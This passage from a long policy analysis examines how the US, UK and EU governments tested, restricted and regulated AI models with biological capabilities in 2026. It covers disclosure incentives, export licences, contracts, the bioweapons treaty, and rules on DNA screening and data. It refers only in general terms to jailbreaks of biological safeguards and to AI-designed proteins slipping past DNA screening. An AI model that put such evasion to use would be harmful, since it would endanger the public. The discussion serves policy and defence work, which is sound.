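where p is the chance that officials restrict the model after a report, L is the resulting loss, q is the chance that they discover the problem anyway, and M is the loss if they do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 20% and L is $500 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If q is 10% and M is $2 billion, the expected cost of silence is $200 million, and the company reports. If an abrupt recall elsewhere convinces the company that p is 60%, the expected cost of reporting rises to $300 million and the company stays silent. Better government testing could reverse this by raising q to 20%, which would increase the expected cost of silence to $400 million.

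Enforcement encourages disclosure only if officials treat a company that comes forward better than one that hides something. The June episode left it unclear whether they do. Anthropic says the US government and UK AISI were among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, yet it lost the product three days after releasing it. Sacks says the company's mistake was refusing to fix a problem, and that other companies should respond promptly. Without seeing the evidence, other developers can't tell whether Anthropic lost the product despite cooperating or because of how it responded to the problem.

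The pressure produced cooperation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the launch of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

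These promises may last only as long as the threat behind them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover much more than computer security.

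Anthropic doesn't seem to have started disclosing less. It disclosed the missing biological filters on its contractors' chats in August and its five cases of suspicious biological use in September. This is some evidence against a severe chilling effect, at least at one company that already favoured disclosure, but nobody can count the weaknesses that other companies chose not to disclose.

Third parties may be more easily deterred from reporting jailbreaks. A university researcher who finds one now knows that reporting it to the government could shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users. A competitor might report one for that very reason. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models, and there is no public evidence that it acted for commercial reasons. An agency that receives such a report should still reproduce the result before acting, unless the danger is immediate.

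### Contracts and the Pentagon dispute

The government can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. They later fell out because Anthropic insisted on safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could limit its use by federal agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the export order arrived in June.

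Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order, and no public evidence proves him wrong. But a company that has recently received such a label can't easily tell a safety decision from a reprisal. The dispute was also unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's biological safeguards, so officials who cut ties over it could lose a useful partner on biology. Anthropic had already built the nuclear classifier with the NNSA's help.

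Memorandum 11 made this sort of pressure more general. According to Mondaq's legal summary, agency heads are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which generally requires the government to pay for work already done. If an agency can later count criticism as part of such a pattern, a company could reasonably doubt how freely it can criticise the agency in the memorandum's voluntary red-team exercises.

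One of those policies could directly affect biological safeguards. It requires national-security agencies to write contracts that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying the AI the agencies rely on. This is sensible, because a supplier could otherwise turn off software in the middle of a military operation. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous biological capability would normally want to add a filter or withdraw the model. OpenAI keeps the right to revoke access to GPT-Rosalind, which seems hard to reconcile with such a clause. It is unclear whether the clause would apply to Livermore's biodefence work.

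A contract could let the developer propose an urgent safety change and give the agency a few days to accept it or move the model to an isolated system. That would protect a military operation without leaving a dangerous version in general use.

### When a test resembles weapons work

Military agencies also have to consider how their tests look to other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 members, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Article I bars them from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it instead of a list of banned germs.

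The rule covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including AI-designed agents unlike any that existed when diplomats wrote the treaty. The same material can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. A separate paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no explicit exception for protective work.

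This makes purpose central, but foreign governments can't observe it directly. The Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to submit annual declarations about their biodefence programmes, but many don't, and nobody routinely checks the declarations. A secret military laboratory that makes new pathogens to test whether a model can design them would be hard to distinguish from one that makes them as weapons.

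| Test | Position under the Convention | Likely view from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Putting written questions to a chatbot | No agent exists | Little concern |
| Laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in | Peaceful purpose is easy to show | Usually acceptable if the agency explains it |
| Designing dangerous agents on a computer | Unsettled, since design can be a step in development | Suspicious, especially in secret |
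| Making a new dangerous agent | Depends on a protective justification that is hard to demonstrate | Close to weapons work |

The protective argument is weaker for a new agent than for an old one. A defence laboratory can cite past weapons programmes as a reason to work on anthrax, but when it makes a pathogen that no adversary has, it creates the threat it is defending against.

#### The projects of 2001

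On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American biodefence projects in The New York Times. Under Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, using harmless material. Under Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a team build a small production plant from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. The team made a harmless bacterium. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

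Officials said all three projects were defensive and allowed. Government lawyers had disagreed about the bomb, because some thought a working copy of a weapon was a weapon whatever the reason for building it. The projects began under President Clinton, but the newspaper reported that his White House had not known their full scope. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations.

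The timing made the suspicion worse because the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Convention in July 2001. Officials told the newspaper that a significant reason was to keep such projects secret. Foreign diplomats could easily have concluded that the United States opposed inspections because it had something to hide.

Bacchus is the closest of the three to a test of biological AI, because it was in effect an uplift trial without the AI. It used a safe organism to study a useful question about real attackers, but still caused diplomatic trouble because it was secret and the government hadn't declared it. Using a harmless substitute therefore solves the safety problem but only part of the diplomatic problem.

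Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control scholar, argued in 2004 that making hypothetical agents for threat assessment could provoke the arms race it was supposed to prevent, and was unlikely to anticipate what an adversary would choose. AI strengthens his argument about an arms race, because a model can produce many more designs than a small secret project could have invented, but it somewhat weakens his argument about anticipating adversaries, since an adversary with the same open model might get similar designs.

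Nearly all audits of AI can be done without making the dangerous agent. Testers can use stand-ins, old measurements and expert judgement, and accept some uncertainty. If an agency believes its case is an exception, treaty lawyers from outside the agency should approve the work before it starts. Openness won't prevent false claims, as Russia's accusations about ordinary laboratories in Ukraine show, but it makes them easier to answer.

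### Academic and foreign developers

These second roles put off some of the developers whom agencies most need to reach. The June order gave a foreign doctoral student in Boston the same legal status as a user in Beijing. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may include the staff who best understand a model's biological safeguards, until the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. University groups often depend on foreign students, so they have good reason to be wary of working with agencies.

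If a foreign developer, such as a British company, lends unpublished weights to an American laboratory, the copy there becomes subject to US export rules. The company could need American permission before the laboratory could send the model back. Testing at UK AISI, or remote access under a contract that keeps the weights in Britain, would avoid this problem.

Some academics can't work with military bodies. Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes, and a group at one of them might have trouble accepting help from Porton Down or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, even for a safety audit. Others could accept it but would worry about being investigated, as the artist Steve Kurtz was by the FBI. A civilian institute could help both groups by asking a military scientist for advice without naming the developer.

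### Remedies

#### Separate testing bodies

The Pentagon already has a model for separating testing from buying. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because officials who had championed a weapon were too forgiving when they tested it. The director doesn't report to the people buying the weapon, and must report to Congress before most major weapons go into full production. But a defense secretary can shrink the office, as Pete Hegseth did in May 2025 when he cut it from 94 people to 46.

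CAISI is less separate from enforcement than it looks, because Lutnick supervises both the centre and the export bureau. UK AISI is more separate, since it can't ban a model and doesn't develop biodefences, but it still belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In biology, it would be a mistake to separate evaluators completely from security agencies, because most of the people who know about weapons programmes work there. Those people can supply questions and advice while a civilian body controls the findings.

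#### Firewalls and safe harbours

The firewalls in Hersman's plan for a fusion centre would keep shared information from regulators and police. A firewall for model testing should also keep it from government buyers, so that a contracting officer can't use confidential information about a model's weaknesses to bargain over price or support a case for ending a contract. A firewall within one department offers little protection if the department's secretary can read the files on both sides, so Congress would probably need to put the restriction into law.

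Safe harbours work better if they protect companies from punishment but not from precautionary restrictions. A company that promptly reports a dangerous capability and helps to fix it could get protection from fines, prosecution and contract termination. The government should still be able to restrict the model temporarily, because reporting a capability doesn't make it less dangerous. Developers would then have less to lose by disclosing, and officials wouldn't have to leave a serious weakness in place.

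Someone also has to decide what counts as a serious weakness. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale focuses on cyber attacks, and a biological version would also need to measure whether the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Companies can help by proposing the scale, but a public body should set the level that triggers a restriction.

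#### Published summaries

Benjamin Trump and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a worrying capability and its wide release an "embargo window". They want the developer or agency to begin by writing down the concern, the evidence needed for release, the outside evaluators and the person who decides. The window would close when a stated task, such as an audit or an update to DNA screening, was complete. They think the 30 days in the June executive order are too short to be a guide for biology.

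The June withdrawal did not meet that standard at its start or its end. The public learned the wording of the order from a leaked letter, and the second letter referred to safeguards and "significant progress" without explaining either in detail. A one-page summary could have named the type of weakness, the tests officials relied on and the change that persuaded them to restore access. This would not have taught anyone how to carry out the jailbreak, especially after Anthropic had blocked it.

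Their paper is less convincing on speed. A window that depends on public-health agencies, screening experts, independent auditors and foreign institutions could last for months, and a rival could release something similar in the meantime. A maximum length would limit the delay.

#### Outside oversight

Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June letter because the law didn't require it. Lawmakers had already written a letter, dated 18 June, questioning the use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Democrats objected to making policy through private letters, and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. These concerns are reasonable, but the models had been back for more than two weeks by the time of the hearing.

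A statute could make checks faster by letting officials restrict a model immediately and requiring a second department to confirm the decision within, for example, seven days. If the evidence was secret, a judge with a security clearance could hear an appeal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company would be helping to write rules that bind it, which is awkward but doesn't make the proposal wrong.

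Work that touches on the Biological Weapons Convention needs overseers who can visit the laboratory as well as read the documents. Congressional staff with security clearances could see a list of all military tests involving biological AI, including small ones. Trusted foreign experts could visit some unclassified work. France invited experts from other countries to review its biodefence activities in 2013. A similar visit to a laboratory that tests AI with harmless stand-ins would reveal few secrets.

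## From joint testing to policy

Oversight can establish whether an agency tested a model properly, but someone still has to act on the result, and often that is the developer. UK AISI reported weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, and the company repaired some of them though no rule required it. Such a repair covers only one company's product, and the company can later change it. To reach other developers, officials have to turn what they learn into a standard, a contract term, a grant condition, a law or an international agreement. By then it is often hard to tell which finding, if any, led to the policy change.

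### Studies, standards and contracts

Governments often begin by commissioning a study. The National Academies' 2025 report, which the Pentagon helped pay for, recommended watching for certain datasets and capabilities. In July 2026 the White House promised an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. The two ideas are similar, but the White House gave the job to its own science office instead of the bodies named in the report, and its policy doesn't cite the report. A study the Pentagon commissioned in 2016 had recommended looking for better strategies than lists of dangerous agents. The July policy moved away from lists, but the study deserves only part of the credit because many scientists had made the same argument by then.

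Technical standards are a better-documented case. The patch to DNA screening software came from Microsoft's finding that AI-redesigned proteins could get past it. NIST has since warned, according to the Congressional Research Service, that current tools might miss AI-designed sequences, and it is working with companies on better standards. The Microsoft result probably influenced that work, though nobody has documented how. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that software which passes a test today may fail a year from now, so someone has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

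Contracts can reach many developers at once. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, requires security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts. Lawfare reports that these standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The act also requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses, according to the research institute LawAI. There is no sign that either provision came from a biological test, and the published summaries don't mention biological misuse. But a department that already assesses its models and writes the results into contracts could add a biological test fairly easily.

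### The July policy on high-risk research

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. It replaced the 2024 policy that had encouraged institutions to review risky computer models voluntarily.

The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets this definition if it involves a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An independent body must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes before a federal agency can fund it.

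The scientist first states in writing whether the proposal meets the definitions. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to avoid the dangerous result. The review body then has about 90 days to advise the funder. It can also check up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not meet the definitions. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A false statement can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf.

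The part of the policy that matters most to developers of biological AI is its exclusion for "purely computational" research. The policy does not prohibit such research, including building models and using them to design new agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The table applies the rule to an invented project on a virus.

| Step in the project | Position under the July policy |
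|---|---|
| A university trains a model on virus data with a federal grant | Not prohibited |
| It does the same with a partner in a country of concern | No federal money |
| It uses the model to design a new virus, but only on a computer | Not prohibited |
| It proposes to make a design that might spread more easily | Needs review, and gets no federal money if it meets the definition of dangerous research |
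| A company without federal life-science funding makes the design | Outside the funding ban; the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

The encouragement in the last row is a little stronger than it looks, because a company that ignores it may harm its chances of future federal funding and of contracts, which the large AI companies want. But the warning concerns laboratory work with biological agents, so it is unlikely to affect a company that only trains and sells models.

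There is a reasonable case for restricting only laboratory work. A design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most designs fail. A broader ban might also cover much vaccine research, and a funding ban wouldn't reach privately funded or foreign developers anyway. But the person who makes a dangerous agent need not be the person who built the model. The policy could stop an American professor from making a dangerous virus with federal money, but it wouldn't stop the professor from publishing the model that designed it. The policy's drafters evidently knew that information alone can do harm, because they included information hazards in their definition of serious consequences.

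The policy calls for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to convene the monitoring group instead of imposing a prohibition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with an outright ban on funding for biological research that uses AI. The policy sets no deadline for the group, names no members, and gives it no duty to publish or power to restrict a model. It specifies much more for the laboratory review body, including a 90-day deadline for setting it up and a duty to report publicly each year.

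That review body must also let law enforcement, intelligence, defence and diplomatic agencies share information that might affect an assessment. Hanke and colleagues found that academic reviews lacked this sort of channel. This one is for laboratory proposals, so an agency worried about a model could use it only once someone applied to make one of the model's designs. The body's required expertise includes cyber security but not AI, although it can add other fields.

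The rules cover government scientists too. Livermore would need the same review before making a potentially dangerous design to test a model's prediction. Work critical to national security can get a faster review, within 30 days, if its potential benefits exceed its risks. The review requirement is another reason for auditors to use harmless stand-ins.

### The November policy on synthesis screening

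On 5 November the White House issued its national policy on synthesis screening, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set. The best public explanation of the policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

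- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines will have to block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

NIST will write the standards and maintain both the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm that determines what belongs on it. DNA companies had long asked for a government database of this kind. NIST will also red-team the software and the suppliers, so companies will no longer be the only ones vouching for their screening. The change fits the weaknesses that outside testers found in 2024, but it is hard to credit their tests alone, because the executive order behind the policy had already asked for screening that officials could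 verify.

Reporting will also change. NTI says the verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set the timing and procedures. Those details matter because most flagged customers are likely to be legitimate virologists. If screeners send in every flag before a person has reviewed it, the FBI could be overwhelmed by false alarms, as it would be with unreviewed chatbot reports.

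*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, reports that scientists cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some key wording vague and worried about orders split among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories can alter DNA without ordering it and that many benchtop machines are already in use. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins.

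The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be in full force by October 2027. Endy doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the administration has asked Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programmes.

#### What AI developers still decide for themselves

The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers. As far as public summaries show, it doesn't require developers to test their models, keep records of what the models design or mark their output. The policy will still affect what a model's users can do, because federally funded scientists will have to get any design they want to make past a verified screener.

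Developers could help NIST by supplying AI-designed sequences for its tests, under controlled access like that Microsoft arranged for its own data. They could also make AI-designed proteins easier to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a watermark that doesn't spoil the proteins' function. A supplier that recognised the mark could ask the customer which tool had produced the sequence and why. Suppliers shouldn't be reassured by a missing mark, because the protein could come from a developer who didn't use the watermark.

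Neither policy requires anyone to examine a model before its developer releases the weights. The July policy applies once a federally funded scientist proposes laboratory work, and the November policy applies once such a scientist orders DNA.

### Controlling the riskiest data

One way to act earlier is to control the data that developers use for training. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting that set early rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains how these controls could work and sets out the five Biosecurity Data Levels that Hanke and colleagues use to decide which models need a review before training.

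| Level | What the data could teach a model, in broad terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread, cross between species and escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment |
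| 4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form |

Level 0 data would stay entirely open. For the other levels, the paper proposes controls that become stricter as the risk rises. A data provider could check users' identities, log who downloaded what, limit the size of downloads and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download the week before someone leaves a job. The most sensitive data would stay in trusted research environments, as would the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous material.

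The evidence for the approach is early but fairly consistent. Leaving out viral data made the protein model ESM3 worse at tasks involving viruses, as it had with Evo 2. The proposal also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, because sequences alone don't reveal enough. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels will need revision if large models can do this generally.

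The controls would cover only new data, not the large public databases that already exist. They might still matter a good deal, because the most informative measurements are expensive and scientists will produce many more of them. Controlling those data might also make it safer to release a model openly, since fewer people could retrain it for harm. To avoid slowing the response to an emergency, the proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

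Security agencies could advise on which data to restrict, since they may know what a hostile programme has tried to obtain. They would have to be careful, because a spy could use a detailed official list of the most dangerous datasets to decide what to steal.

Current American policy mostly aims instead to provide more and better data for AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists a section on biological data for AI in the 2026 defence act, and a Senate bill, S. 4069, would have NIST develop standards to make biological datasets ready for use in models. This aim is compatible with limiting misuse if the standards include a label for risk. Adding one now would take much less work than sorting the data later.

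### The commission and the bills

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, has been unusually good at getting its ideas into bills. In its April 2025 action plan, the commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, a national office to coordinate biotechnology, and better access to biological data. The commission worried mainly that China would overtake the United States, so misuse of AI was only a small part of the plan.

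In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 with many biotechnology provisions. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) presented them alongside the action plan. The Senate committee's version goes further on AI. NSCEB says Section 1654 of that version would require the defence secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would restrict the department's purchases of models. Section 882 would stop certain organisations that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive information on synthetic biology to foreign entities of concern.

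The commission has succeeded because several of its members sit in Congress. Its chair, Senator Todd Young, and two other commissioners also introduced a pair of bills in September, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bills would protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data from malicious actors, but they focus more on preventing data theft than on what a model might learn from the data.

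| Measure | What it would do | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools; guard against AI's use for biological and other weapons | Introduced |
| S. 4069 | Have NIST set standards for AI-ready biological data | Introduced |
| S. 4363 | Have the next biodefence threat assessment cover engineering biology and out-of-date legal powers | Introduced |
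| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Extend DNA screening beyond federal grantees | Introduced in both chambers |
| S. 5502 and H.R. 10569 | Protect biotechnology facilities as critical infrastructure | Introduced |
| S. 5522 and H.R. 10568 | Do the same for genetic data systems | Introduced |
| Section 1654 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Create the Pentagon framework and limit purchases of AI models | Approved in committee; not law |

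Most of these bills will probably expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though members can reintroduce them in the next one. The defence bill has the best chance of passing, since Congress has passed one every year for decades. The full House had approved its version by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). But the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress. Negotiators could also easily drop Section 1654 from the final text.

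If Section 1654 survived, it would be the most direct link yet between a biological evaluation and a commercial consequence for a developer. The Pentagon would have to define an unacceptable result, which CAISI's agreements don't do. The provision would have less effect on academic tools, because the Pentagon doesn't need to buy a model it can download for free.

The screening bills might write a response to the Microsoft finding into law. NTI wants Congress to merge them and cover every supplier and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had already urged Congress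 to put screening into law so that each new administration wouldn't reverse the last one's rules. The long gap after the withdrawal of Biden's framework makes the case for legislation hard to dispute.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to set risk thresholds in advance, send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, use independent outside evaluators in most cases and report serious incidents. The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company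 signs the code, and the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code seems to have influenced practice in America. According to the Congressional Research Service, a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the same four risks that the code covers. OpenAI signed the code, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

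The European rules do much less about specialised biological models. Official guidelines define a general-purpose model partly by whether it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training Evo 2 took more than enough computing power to meet the guidelines' threshold, but the model generates DNA, so it would probably fall outside the definition. Security agencies also have little role in the system, because the AI Office is a civilian body and the Act leaves national security to the member states.

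Britain has no equivalent law. It relies on UK AISI's relationships with developers, voluntary guidance on DNA screening and public funding. The new AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million national initiative, and one of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The British approach gets findings to a developer quickly, as the repairs at OpenAI showed. The European approach is slower, but a company can't opt out when relations go bad unless it leaves the market.

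American rules on DNA synthesis screening may spread abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and argues that conditions on access to the US market could make screening a global norm in practice. A foreign supplier that wanted to sell to American universities would have a good reason to seek certification. Hopkins also recommends matching American rules to international standards, which would spare suppliers a different test in each country.

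Formal international agreements have moved more slowly. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He gave no technical details, and the proposal doesn't seem to be based on any published evaluation of a model.

China has joined some of the discussions and signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western AI scientists proposed as a "red line" that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins had earlier helped write biosecurity guidelines for researchers, with the Convention in mind. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's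 Belfer Center, recommends treaties and shared technical standards, but only after the United States has its own safeguards.

Joint research would be much harder to arrange. The executive order behind the July policy named China as an example of a country of concern, so a federally funded American group probably couldn't run even a harmless computer test with a Chinese university. The governments could still warn each other about a dangerous capability, or agree on what DNA suppliers should check, without funding each other's scientists. Both have an interest in doing so because a pandemic that started in one country would spread to the other.

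### Who shapes the rules

Officials can't write sensible rules for biological AI without the companies' help. A developer knows how its model behaves with the safeguards off, how often its classifier interferes with legitimate scientific work and what a new test would cost. OpenAI, for example, offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT's biological safeguards. OpenAI should learn a lot from the entries, but the government learns about them only if the company shares them. People with this expertise also tend to move to the companies. The Hindustan Times reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the large study of novices at Scale AI, has worked at OpenAI since June.

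Companies may recommend rules that suit them. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation, among the main challenges for screening policy. Capture can happen without dishonesty. If the only people in the room who understand a test work for the company that designed it, the test is likely to become the standard.

The proposals of 2026 differ most in whom they would bind and who would check.

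| Proposal | Who would have new duties | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, May | OpenAI, by its own choice | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic's policy proposal, June | Developers of frontier models | Developers test and publish; a government agency holds them accountable |
| Open letter to Congress, June | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and the equipment to make it | Congress would decide |
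| Belfer Center | Developers of frontier models, all DNA suppliers, buyers of sensitive equipment | Government-licensed private auditors, for the models |
| NTI | All DNA suppliers and benchtop manufacturers | NIST tests, under Commerce Department rules |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Providers and users of risky new data | Data providers, with independent checks on what leaves a secure environment |

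The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the open letter asking Congress to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed. The law seems to be a good idea that also suits the AI companies. The letter is the easiest case to be cynical about, because the law would regulate another industry, cost AI companies almost nothing and prevent some of the harm their models might do. But leaders of American DNA companies, Nobel laureates and security experts from both parties also signed, and most independent biosecurity groups want the same law.

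According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's proposal would require AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Anthropic already does most of the first three, so the rules would require less change from it than from a rival that publishes little. That doesn't make the rules bad, but it is a reason to examine the fourth requirement closely, because an agency with real powers could burden Anthropic as well. The proposal's second part, on preparing society for biological and cyber threats, would presumably fall largely to governments.

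OpenAI's framework differs in that it describes the company's own procedures and doesn't ask for a law. It could still influence one, since official rules may follow an industry's own, as the first DNA screening guidance broadly did. Official rules can then keep the weaknesses of the industry's version. DNA screening guidance, for example, relied on companies to vouch for themselves until this year.

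Independent groups tend to ask for outside checks and measurable results. The Belfer Center proposes that the government define safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them, using NIST or CAISI standards. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, has set targets for DNA screening by 2030. The targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) include more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising worrying sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to those that screen, about 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. That would be a large improvement, but more than a quarter of suppliers might still miss one.

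For that reason, Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This makes sense for security, but it would also prevent customers, journalists and most scientists from finding out whether a company had failed its test or had persuaded officials to treat it leniently. Testing AI models raises the same problem. If CAISI keeps its findings secret and a rule then turns out weaker than expected, outsiders can't tell whether the test results were reassuring or the companies lobbied successfully.

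These groups also have some ties to the industry. NTI's website carries the account of DeepMind's watermark, and SecureBio sells tests to AI companies. Their experts are also a small circle. Hanke and Pannu both helped write the data levels, and each led one of the main papers on how to assess biological models. This overlap makes their proposals fit together well, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked independently.

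The drafting of the EU code shows how much openness can help. Independent experts led the work, about 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the AI Office published three drafts before the final version. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that the large developers had privileged access, including separate workshops. It could be specific because the process was partly public, and anyone could compare the drafts to see which duties had become weaker.

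American officials could do something similar without revealing any tests. When NIST writes its screening standards, it could publish each draft, the companies' written comments and the reason for every major change. If a reason was secret, NIST could give the full explanation to congressional staff with clearances and say publicly that it had done so. It could also publish the share of suppliers that failed each year's tests without naming them. Congress could use that number to see whether the policy was working, and it would be of very little use to a buyer planning an attack.
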